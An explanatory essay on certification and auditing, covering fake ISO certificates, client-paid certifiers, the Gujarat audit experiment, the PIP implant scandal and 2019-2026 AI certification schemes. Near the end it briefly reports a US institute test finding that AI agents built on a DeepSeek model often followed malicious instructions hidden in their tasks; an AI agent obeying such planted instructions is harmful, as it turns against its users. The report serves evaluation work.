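The last column is inferred from their descriptions, and it shows why forgery is the smaller problem. In principle, a buyer can expose a forged certificate with a phone call, but only a factory visit could expose the last two types. About 70 per cent of the interviewees thought that outright counterfeits were not the majority, because a real certificate cost only a little more. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral think the paperwork-only type is probably the most common.

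Close to 90 per cent of the interviewees described lax audits, and around 70 per cent said a firm might renew its certificate without a visit from the auditor. These percentages count interviewees rather than certificates. The interviewees also recommended one another, and people who volunteer to talk about fakes have probably met more of them than most. The interviews are therefore poor evidence of how common the faking is, though they are good evidence of how it works.

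The problem isn't limited to China, and interviewees thought that unused systems were widespread elsewhere too. More than a decade earlier, Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, had interviewed almost 50 managers and employees away from their workplaces so that they could speak freely. He sorted them into enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators", and found that support for the system was often superficial. He came to see certification as a rite of passage that organisations go through for its own sake. Employees in such a firm may keep honest, accurate records, but regard them as a chore for the auditor's benefit and do the actual work as before.

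The best evidence that how well a site implements a standard matters comes from the environmental standard ISO 14001, because pollution is easier to compare between sites than quality. Research on individual facilities found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified ones. However, certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it badly did not. Both groups held the same certificate, so an outsider could not have used it to tell them apart.

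### Who keeps to the system once the auditor has gone

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply with the standard. They complied more fully when customers monitored them and when the firms expected those customers to punish them for falling short.

This makes sense for the firm, because running the system properly costs money every day and the certificate brings in the same orders either way. A customer who inspects the factory and might cancel the contract gives the firm much more reason to run the system properly than an auditor who visits once a year, by appointment.

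A firm's reasons for certifying matter too. Corbett and colleagues cite a survey of American firms by Naveh and Marcus, which found that ISO 9000 was worth more to firms that went beyond its requirements, and Australian research in which firms with a broader set of reasons for certifying reported better results. Both findings rely on firms' own reports, and firms that put more effort into a system may be inclined to think well of it. Corbett and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit all of this. They suggest that preparing for ISO 9000 may prompt firms with the potential to be well run to realise it, while firms without that potential get little except the certificate.

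A certificate is supposed to save buyers the trouble of inspecting. But if firms follow the standard mainly because buyers inspect, the certificate is least reliable for the buyers who don't inspect and therefore need it most. Small buyers may still benefit, but only if they share a factory with a demanding customer such as a German carmaker, because the factory probably won't run a separate, sloppier system for everybody else. They can't learn from the certificate alone whether they share a factory with such a customer.

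For this reason, several managers in the Chinese interviews no longer relied on the certificate and audited certified suppliers exactly as they would uncertified ones. Multinational buyers of Pakistani surgical instruments had done the same.

### When the paper costs less than the work

The strict certificate worked in the invented market because it cost a careless seller 50 and a careful one only 15. American firms in the 1990s faced a similar situation, since many sites failed their first audit.

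Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral put the usual time to prepare for certification at 12 to 18 months, but most interviewees said that by the mid-2010s a firm in China could be certified in about three months or less. One had been offered a certificate for about €6,000. The two researchers also cite a 2015 survey by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, in which about 7 per cent of organisations said they had taken less than three months. Among those certified in the previous three years, the share was close to 12 per cent.

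Prices like these narrow the gap between 15 and 50, and they also give careful firms a reason to skip the proper audit. If any seller can buy the certificate for 5, a careful seller who used to pay 15 for a proper audit saves 10, and buyers see the same certificate. The careful seller may go on making safe goods, but it no longer has any reason to go through the audit that would have shown they are safe.

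The text of the standard was much the same in Ohio and Zhejiang, but compliance was not checked equally closely, so whether a certificate required real change depended on the auditor and the customer. This limits how far the American gains apply elsewhere. Corbett and colleagues measured firms that had gone through demanding audits early, when few rivals were certified, and even their gains may have come partly from higher prices.

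Exports can rise even where certification requires almost nothing of a firm. The certified Zhejiang firms pulled ahead between 2005 and 2007, when practitioners in China were already complaining about fake certificates. Buyers may have trusted the certificates more in those years than they did a decade later. Or they may never have trusted them much, but still required one before sending their own inspectors to a supplier. A certificate that nobody believes can still increase exports if buyers use it to decide which factories to visit, though the buyers are then checking quality themselves, at their own expense.

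## Certifiers paid by the firms they judge

The lax audits that managers in China described have a commercial explanation. A factory that wants an ISO 9001 certificate picks and pays its certifier, and can replace it the following year. An auditor who finds that nobody really tests the rubber has to report this to the client who is paying for the visit.

Suppose the certifier makes a profit of €1,000 a year on this client, which would normally stay ten more years. If refusing the certificate creates a 50% chance that the client leaves, refusing costs it about €5,000 on average. If wrongly passing the factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed, and the scandal would cost the certifier €1 million, the expected cost is €1,000. The certifier therefore does better by passing the factory, even if nobody offers a bribe.

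Clients who shop around make this worse, because a certifier known to be lenient attracts new clients as well as keeping old ones. Shopping around also rewards certifiers who skip the work. If both sides know what the report will conclude, measuring anything wastes money, and the certifier who measures nothing can charge the least.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million car emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State, where drivers could shop around. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer after failing their car. The comparison is not an experiment, but there is no obvious reason for cars to be cleaner where garages are closer together.

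### What a good name is worth

The usual defense of certifiers paid by the firms they judge is that they need a good reputation to stay in business. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when that is enough to keep them honest.

In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one item, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers will pay what the item is worth if they know its quality, but they learn it only after using the item. A certifier can measure quality perfectly at a cost $c$ and charges a fee $p$. Only producers with quality above $2p$ pay the fee. The others sell uncertified at a price of $p$, their average quality.

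The certifier can also sell a lie. For a bribe it will certify an item of any quality as a perfect 1. A producer who would otherwise have sold uncertified for $p$ gains $1-p$ from the lie and will pay nearly that much for it. The certifier values each euro of bribe at $\lambda$, which is 1 for cash and less for favours such as extra consulting work. Buyers discover the lie when they use the item, and nobody ever trusts that certifier again. So the certifier stays honest if

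$$\lambda(1-p) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(1-2p)(p-c)$$

The left side is the bribe. On the right, $(1-2p)(p-c)$ is the profit an honest certifier earns each period, and $\delta$ is what a euro next period is worth to the certifier today. The fraction adds up all the future periods.

If measuring costs nothing, the most profitable fee is 0.25, which brings in 0.125 a period. The bribe is 0.75, or six periods' profit. The table gives the lowest $\delta$ at which the certifier turns down the bribe. The last two rows change Strausz's assumptions.

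| Situation | Lowest value of next period's euro that keeps the certifier honest |
|---|---|
| Bribe comes as favours worth half as much to the certifier | 0.75 |
| Cash bribe, one certifier, buyers discover every lie | 0.86 |
| The same, but two certifiers split the market | 0.92 |
| One certifier, but buyers discover only one lie in ten | 0.98 |

Competition makes honesty harder to sustain because each certifier has less future business to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards a single certifier, which may have to charge more than an ordinary monopolist would. A higher fee leaves better goods uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified goods, so producers have less to gain from a bribe. In the example, the fee that best protects honesty is about 0.29.

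Reputation therefore keeps a patient certifier with a lot of future business honest, provided buyers find out about false passes and care who issued them. Strausz assumes they always do. He also assumes producers never come back, so the certifier has no repeat business to gain by pleasing them. Both assumptions favour honesty. He thinks known cases of corrupt certifiers are fairly rare, but a certifier whose false passes nobody discovers would look like an honest one.

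In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) drop the assumption that every buyer is wary. They model agencies that rate the safety of bonds and are paid by the bonds' sellers. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when they expect to lose less from a damaged reputation. In the published version, Bolton and colleagues also find that competition between agencies can make matters worse, because a seller can buy several ratings and publish the most favorable one.

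### Gujarat changes who hires the auditor

We can't work out from theory how common false passes are. Someone not paid by the client has to measure the same thing again soon afterwards, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 a court order there had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the state pollution board. The scheme had the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years and could lose them for false reports. A team could take on no more than 15 plants, and no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row.

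Plants, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the prices were further evidence of this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes.

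- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

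Near the end, the same colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat visit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

So the new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false passes. An auditor who invents a figure has reason to choose one that passes without attracting attention, and the old auditors often reported readings just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 per cent of the repeat readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

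About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation is the typical spread between readings). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it was in water pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings are genuine.

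The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Honest reports led the dirtiest plants to clean up but not the moderately dirty ones, because the pollution board rarely penalised the moderately dirty ones. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than one case in ten. When a plant was above ten times the limit, it did so in more than seven cases in ten.

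### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them got the whole package. With 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have revealed much.

They do argue that most of the parts would fail alone. If the auditor gets more money but nobody checks its work, it can keep the extra or pass some back to the plant. If officials repeat the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If an official assigns the auditor but the plant can bargain down the fee, the auditor may not be able to afford to measure anything.

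There is some separate evidence for the bonus's effect. Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year as the plants got cleaner, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. There was no such jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus caused the jump, but another change affecting those plants that winter could also have caused it. The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after one of their clients had a repeat visit.

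The most telling result comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. So the new rules did not simply attract better auditors. A lack of money also does not seem to be the whole explanation, since a firm could have spent its extra income on better work for all its clients.

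The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the engineers who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator also used its powers, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. More truthful audits may change nothing where nobody acts on a bad report.

### Eight visits to a breast implant factory

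The auditors in Gujarat often had not carried out their checks. In Europe's best-known certification failure, the certifier visited the firm, but the law did not require it to check the right things.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled most of them with its own cheap gel, made from industrial silicone, instead of the medical gel described in its files. After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French health agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved material.

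All that time the implants carried the CE mark, with the number of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, beside it. As PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland had to approve the quality system for design and production, examine the design file, and inspect the factory periodically to check that PIP was following the system. The law allowed it to make unannounced visits and have products tested, but did not require it to.

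TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never tested an implant or checked the purchase records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors, which is easy to do when visits are announced.

The gel invoices would have been harder to hide. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of medical gel, so if its invoices add up to only 8 tonnes, the implants also contain something else. An auditor can check this at a desk without knowing anything about silicone.

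In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. Courts took much longer to decide whether the certifier was also to blame. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had read the delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

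A certifier that never looks at the records is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a Toulon court found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the country's top court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after the inspection, the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

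None of this resembles the punishment in Strausz's model, where buyers abandon a dishonest certifier at once. Hardly any patients choose an implant based on its certifier, identified by the four digits next to the CE mark.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes from 2021, required notified bodies to do many of the things that TÜV Rheinland could have done. They had to audit manufacturers every year and make an unannounced audit, taking samples to test, at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they also had to check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matched the number of devices it made. Generally, nobody could lead the audits of one manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers also had to disclose earlier applications to other notified bodies, which makes shopping around easier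 to spot. But they still chose and paid their notified bodies.

Supervision of the notified bodies also got stricter, and teams from several countries and the Commission examined each one before it could start work. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation 765/2008 setting out the requirements for accreditation* (2022) lists 49 notifications under the old medical devices directive and 32 under its replacement. Manufacturers complained of long queues, and in 2023 lawmakers gave them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to get their new certificates. In Strausz's model, certifiers are more honest when there are fewer of them and each is busier. But having fewer certifiers also slows certification, so patients have to wait for the devices.

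### Seventy-two suspensions, then 160

In its 2022 evaluation, the European Commission counted the notifications that member states had suspended or withdrawn each year, and it takes this figure as proof that supervision improved across all products. A notification is a member state's statement that a certain body may do the checks under a certain EU law.

| Year | Suspended or withdrawn |
|---|---|
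| 2010 to 2012 | 2 to 4 a year |
| 2013 | 72 |
| 2014 | 64 |
| 2015 | 72 |
| 2016 | 160 |
| 2017 | 40 |
| 2018 | 28 |
| 2019 | 40 |
| 2020 | 37 |

The table is weak evidence for the Commission's conclusion that the 2008 framework made member states supervise more strictly, though they may well have done so. The EU's database had no category for suspended notifications until 2013, so the earlier figures leave out any suspensions, and at least part of the jump comes from the new category. The framework had also been in place for several years by then. The PIP scandal, which became front-page news at the end of 2011, fits the timing of the jump better.

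The total counts notifications, so a laboratory that checks toys, lifts and radios can add three to it by closing down. The 2016 peak came when most of a package of ten revised product laws took effect and member states had to notify their bodies again, so some of the 160 may be administrative changes.

Member states suspended or withdrew 40 notifications in 2017, about 1.5 per cent of that year's 2,708, and 160 the year before, perhaps 6 per cent. These shares are modest, and the changes are hard to interpret. More suspensions can mean stricter supervisors or worse notified bodies, and the later fall can mean that the bad bodies had gone or that supervisors had lost interest.

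The same Commission report on accreditation contains an example of how such counts mislead. Accreditors review one another, and the "non-conformities" they recorded rose from 71 in 2019 to 239 in 2021. But from 2021 the count also included "concerns", which had previously been listed separately and numbered 170 in 2019. Reviewers also carried out 25 reviews in 2021, up from 16 in 2019. Counting concerns in both years, the problems found per review fell from 15 to fewer than 10.

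The Gujarat measure would be better. Officials could pick notified bodies at random every year, have a few of each body's certified products retested, and publish the share that should have failed. That figure would be comparable from year to year.

### Which auditors find more

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions that Western brands had commissioned at their suppliers' factories in poorer countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had been to that factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when everyone on it was a man.

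Nobody repeated these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. Buyers may pay for the audit mainly at factories they already distrust, in which case the extra violations would be real and unrelated to who paid. Credit ratings give some support to the simpler reading, that who pays affects the findings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

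The finding about repeat visits is a reason to rotate auditors, but Gujarat already made plants change audit firms after three years, and nearly a third of readings were still false passes. The next firm wanted the work just as much as the last one had. Rotation can stop an auditor from becoming friends with the factory manager, but it doesn't stop a client from looking for a lenient firm. Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, so there was a little demand for accurate audits even in Gujarat.

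### Remedies that someone has tested, and the others

Only the Gujarat package has been tested in a randomised trial, and the state then adopted most of it. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the evaluation, the revised scheme of January 2015 assigns auditors at random, sets their fee in advance and has academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them, and that plants pay a fixed charge. Neither description of the statewide scheme mentions the accuracy bonus, although the evidence for the bonus on its own is stronger than for the repeat visits on their own. Nobody seems to have measured false passes again since the scheme went statewide.

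India's national government has adopted one part of the idea. Its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025 according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing firms with which they have family, financial or consulting ties. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the environment minister was promoting third-party audits as a way to fight illegal mining. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fund to pay the auditors, and repeat audits by regulators. Random assignment may achieve little without these if Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts depend on one another.

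European law requires surprise visits and material checks, but nobody appears to have compared manufacturers with and without them. These measures closely target the kind of fraud PIP committed, and the next fraud may be different. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

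*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, presents a model in which making certifiers more liable for their mistakes can reduce outsiders' trust in certificates when clients need a certificate whatever it costs. Making clients liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and raises trust. If the model is right, Mas's four years in prison may have done more good than a decade of lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland, though the model deals with certifiers in general and nobody has tested it on notified bodies.

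Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, propose making certificates less informative. In Strausz's model the most valuable lie is a perfect score. If the certifier can announce only that an item passed, a bad producer who bribes the certifier gets only the price of an average pass, so it can offer less as a bribe. Nobody has tried this deliberately, but the CE mark and the ISO 9001 certificate already show only a pass with no score, and certifiers are still lenient.

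Assigning certifiers to exporters would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where the law required plants to be audited. A firm that holds an ISO 9001 certificate by choice can respond to a strict assigned certifier by switching to an unaccredited one or one abroad. A government could assign the inspectors if inspection were compulsory, as it was in Japan, but some firms would still avoid inspection. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about three in ten plants filed no audit report, although the official penalty was closure, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants were among them.

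## What an AI certificate attests, 2019 to 2026

Engineers in Gujarat could recheck the auditors' readings because both groups measured the same thing, such as the soot in a chimney. A foreign buyer of AI can ask for several kinds of proof, but most don't include a measurement that someone else could repeat.

Suppose a small company in Singapore sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a logistics firm in Hamburg wants to buy it. The software runs on a large language model that the company rents from a big AI developer. The Hamburg firm wants to know whether the software ranks applicants well and whether it marks down women, older people or applicants with foreign names. The firm would struggle to find out even after a year of use, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

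These are the main kinds of proof on offer in December 2026.

| Proof | What somebody examines | Who does it | How often | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's procedures for AI | A private certifier | Every year, with full renewal every three | Auditors' fees and staff time |
| AI Verify report (Singapore) | Procedures, and some behaviour of the product | Usually the seller | When the seller chooses | Free software and staff time |
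| CE mark on a hiring tool (from December 2027) | Procedures and a technical file | The seller | Before sale, and after major changes | €23,850 to €40,400, by one estimate |
| Test by a government institute | Dangerous abilities and misbehaviour of leading models | Government scientists | Around some releases | Mainly staff time |
| China's pre-release filing | Training data and answers to set questions | The seller or a hired tester, then officials | Before public release | Staff time or a tester's fee |
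| AIUC-1 certificate | Procedures and behaviour of AI agents | Private auditors and testers | Tests every quarter | Auditors' and testers' fees |

### A certificate for the company

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001. KPMG (2025), which sells advice on the standard, says such a system should state who is responsible for AI, identify its risks, look after data quality and monitor AI systems for as long as they run. An annex contains 38 controls, and each company writes a statement explaining which ones apply to it and why it has left out the others.

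The Singapore company might record that its tool could favour men, and commit to comparing, before every release, the shares of men and women it shortlists. The auditor would ask to see the comparisons. A rival might record the same risk but commit to reviewing complaints every quarter, and the auditor would ask to see the minutes. Both could pass, because the standard sets no limit on the gap between men and women. The certificate also has a stated scope, so the buyer has to check that it covers the department that makes the hiring tool.

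According to AI CERTs, a trade site, a certificate usually lasts three years, and auditors check every year that the company still qualifies. The first audit has two stages, as it does for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. Auditors generally read documents in the first stage and check whether people follow them in the second.

The auditors had no specialised rules until July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body, explains that the certification market was new and certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria. By then the best-known buyers, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, already had their certificates, which they announced within four months of one another, starting in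 late 2024. Their auditors may have been excellent, but certifiers had to decide largely for themselves what an AI auditor should know. Singapore Standards has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006 as a national standard, so certifiers in Singapore and Germany can work to the same text.

ISO's survey of certificates does not yet count those for ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's summary of the survey for 2024 covers 16 standards, including ones for road safety and sustainable events, but not this one. The information-security standard had 96,709 certificates, which roughly indicates how many companies are already familiar with this kind of audit.

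### A test report from Singapore

In January 2019, Singapore's government published a model framework of advice for companies that use AI. In 2022 it added AI Verify, which combines a checklist of procedures with free software that companies run on their own systems. The software measures, among other things, whether a model is equally accurate for different groups and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. At first it worked only on models that sort or score images and tables of data, so in 2024 Singapore released a second tool, Project Moonshot, for language models.

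The company gets a report rather than a certificate. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. But the report can contain findings that others can check. For example, if it shows that the tool shortlists 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, the Hamburg firm could rerun the test on the same version of the tool, using the same applications.

The weak point is who chose the applications. A test on applicants in Singapore is little evidence of how the tool handles Germans who list apprenticeships and school-leaving exams that it has rarely processed. Such a gap between men and women is also hard to detect in a small sample. To have a four in five chance of finding it at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester would need about 1,450 men and 1,450 women. Few small employers have that many applicants in a year.

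Singapore also tried outside testers in a 2025 pilot, in which the foundation that runs AI Verify paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. Ready-made test data rarely suited the job, so testers had to build their own. Tests built for one product give better evidence about that product, but they make it harder to compare the product with its rivals.

Singapore has mapped AI Verify onto ISO/IEC 42001, which saves companies some duplicate paperwork. Neither one counts as proof under EU law.

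### In Germany the seller checks itself

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires a conformity assessment only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names, find that for employment, education, credit and most other high-risk uses, the seller must assess its own system, and no notified body takes part.

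From 2 December 2027, the Singapore company will have to go through these steps before selling a new tool in Germany.

1. It works out whether the tool is high-risk. A system that plays only a minor part in decisions can escape the label, but not if it profiles people, which ranking applicants does.
2. It sets up a quality management system that covers design, testing, data and the handling of incidents.
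3. It writes a technical file on how the tool works, which data trained and tested it, and how accurate it is. The tool must also keep logs and let a person overrule it.
4. It checks its own system and file against the law, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which can be digital for software.
5. It appoints a representative in the EU and enters the tool in an EU database.
6. After the sale it monitors how the tool performs, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

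The mark will therefore carry no four-digit number, just as a kettle's mark carries none. The Hamburg firm also has duties, such as telling staff representatives and applicants that it uses the tool.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, a trade article by Mills (2026), attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added costs for certain high-risk systems. A company that keeps €1,000 a year from each customer would need 24 to 41 customers to recover that in a year. Companies that have no quality management system may pay far more. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, by Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), puts the cost of building one at €193,000 to €330,000.

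None of this is compulsory yet. The rules for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to National Law Review, that law took effect on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to slow progress in setting up the national bodies that will run the assessments. Rules for AI inside products such as machinery, toys and medical devices start later still, on 2 August 2028. A tool already on sale when its rules begin need not comply unless its design changes significantly, which gives the company a reason to enter Germany early.

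European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) sets out how late the standards are. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So far only one standard has earned the presumption of conformity that makes European standards so useful to sellers. It is EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

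EN 18286 is about procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for a quality management system at organisations that provide AI, whatever their sector, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The company still has to show for itself that it meets the requirements on accuracy, training data and human oversight. The language model the tool is built on falls under separate rules. The Commission has not requested standards for such models, and its code of practice for their developers carries no presumption of conformity.

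Companies that sell AI have a strong interest in what the missing standards will require, and outsiders find the drafting hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's 27 November notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called for more openness about how the standards bodies draft them.

A German buyer who doubts the mark can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecoms. It became the country's market surveillance authority for the AI Act on 29 July.

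### Where the EU requires an outside check

Only some biometric systems and AI in certain products covered by other EU laws need outside checks, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The maker of a face-recognition system may do the check itself only by fully applying harmonised standards. Most of these standards do not exist, so for now the maker would need a notified body, and none may be available. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned after lawmakers agreed the omnibus that countries could start naming notified bodies for AI only after further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. It expects bottlenecks as the 2028 deadline approaches. Its members have an interest in more time, but they also went through the queues that followed Europe's last reform of medical device rules.

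For AI in products, the Act uses the product's own assessment procedure. Jacobs and colleagues object that software counts as high-risk only if the product already needed an outside check, so adding AI to a product that needed none may trigger no check, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. The EU's machinery law partly addresses this by requiring outside checks for safety functions that learn. Several modules in these product procedures also require no audit of the maker's quality system, so nobody outside the company checks how it monitors the AI after sale.

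### Proof from governments and private firms

Britain set up the first government testing institute for AI, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States, Singapore and others have similar institutes. They test the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for misbehaviour. Developers usually cooperate voluntarily. The institutes publish findings but do not issue certificates, and they would have no reason to test a tool for ranking job applicants. At most, the Singapore company could point out that an institute had tested the model underlying the tool.

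An institute can also test a foreign product without the maker's help. In September 2025 the American institute reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The test looks relevant to anyone buying an AI agent, but a buyer in a third country has to consider that the tester works for the American government and that DeepSeek's main rivals are American.

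China's scheme has the most exact pass marks of these schemes. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that can influence public opinion have had to assess it and file it with the internet regulator. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, the assessor puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. Officials then question the service themselves. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had passed.

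The forbidden content includes discrimination, which a German employer would care about, but the first category on the list is content that violates "core socialist values". The scheme is also the reverse of Japan's export inspection, which blocked the export of shoddy matches but allowed their sale at home. China checks AI services offered to its own public and exempts other services, so a Chinese company could sell abroad a tool that it had never filed.

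Private firms have started their own schemes. In 2025 an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines an audit of procedures with new tests every quarter. The start-up also arranges insurance for agents, so it could lose money by passing a bad one, a risk most certifiers don't face.

### Documents or change?

A certificate is informative if a careless seller has to change more than a careful one to get it. How hard an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is to get probably depends at least as much on a company's experience of audits as on its care with AI. AI CERTs observes that security teams who know ISO/IEC 27001 find the new audit easier to fit in. A large careless company with such a team may therefore find the certificate easier to get than a careful start-up with nine employees, in which case buyers learn from the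 certificate which seller is larger.

The standard can still prompt change, because companies that have never compared their shortlists by sex will have to consider doing so, and some will find a problem and fix it. But a company can also write the comparison into its procedures, file the results and keep selling the same tool. ISO 9001 audits had the same weakness, and an AI auditor also can't watch a physical test, such as a worker testing rubber at the loading bay.

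EU law requires more, because some of its rules apply to the product itself. A tool that keeps no logs, or that nobody can overrule, can't lawfully carry the CE mark after December 2027. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to standards that are not ready. Sellers must state how accurate their tools are, so a careless seller could meet much of the requirement by honestly stating a poor figure. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Whether the fines deter anybody depends on how often the authorities check, and they very rarely check ordinary goods.

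China's filing probably forces the most change before release, because a developer whose model gives 150 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions has to alter the model or filter its output. So a scheme can be hard to pass and still prove little that a foreign buyer cares about.

### What a gauge could do for a sewing machine

An inspector could check a Japanese sewing machine's shuttle with a gauge and sew a test seam. If the seam was straight, the customer's would probably be straight too, because a customer in Ohio would use much the same cloth and thread as the inspector in Osaka.

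Software is easier to inspect than sewing machines in one respect. Sewing machines from one factory differ slightly, so an inspector has to sample each shipment, whereas copies of a program are identical and a test of one applies to all of them. But the inputs to an AI model vary. Every job application is new, and a model that handles 1,000 of them well can mishandle the next for no visible reason.

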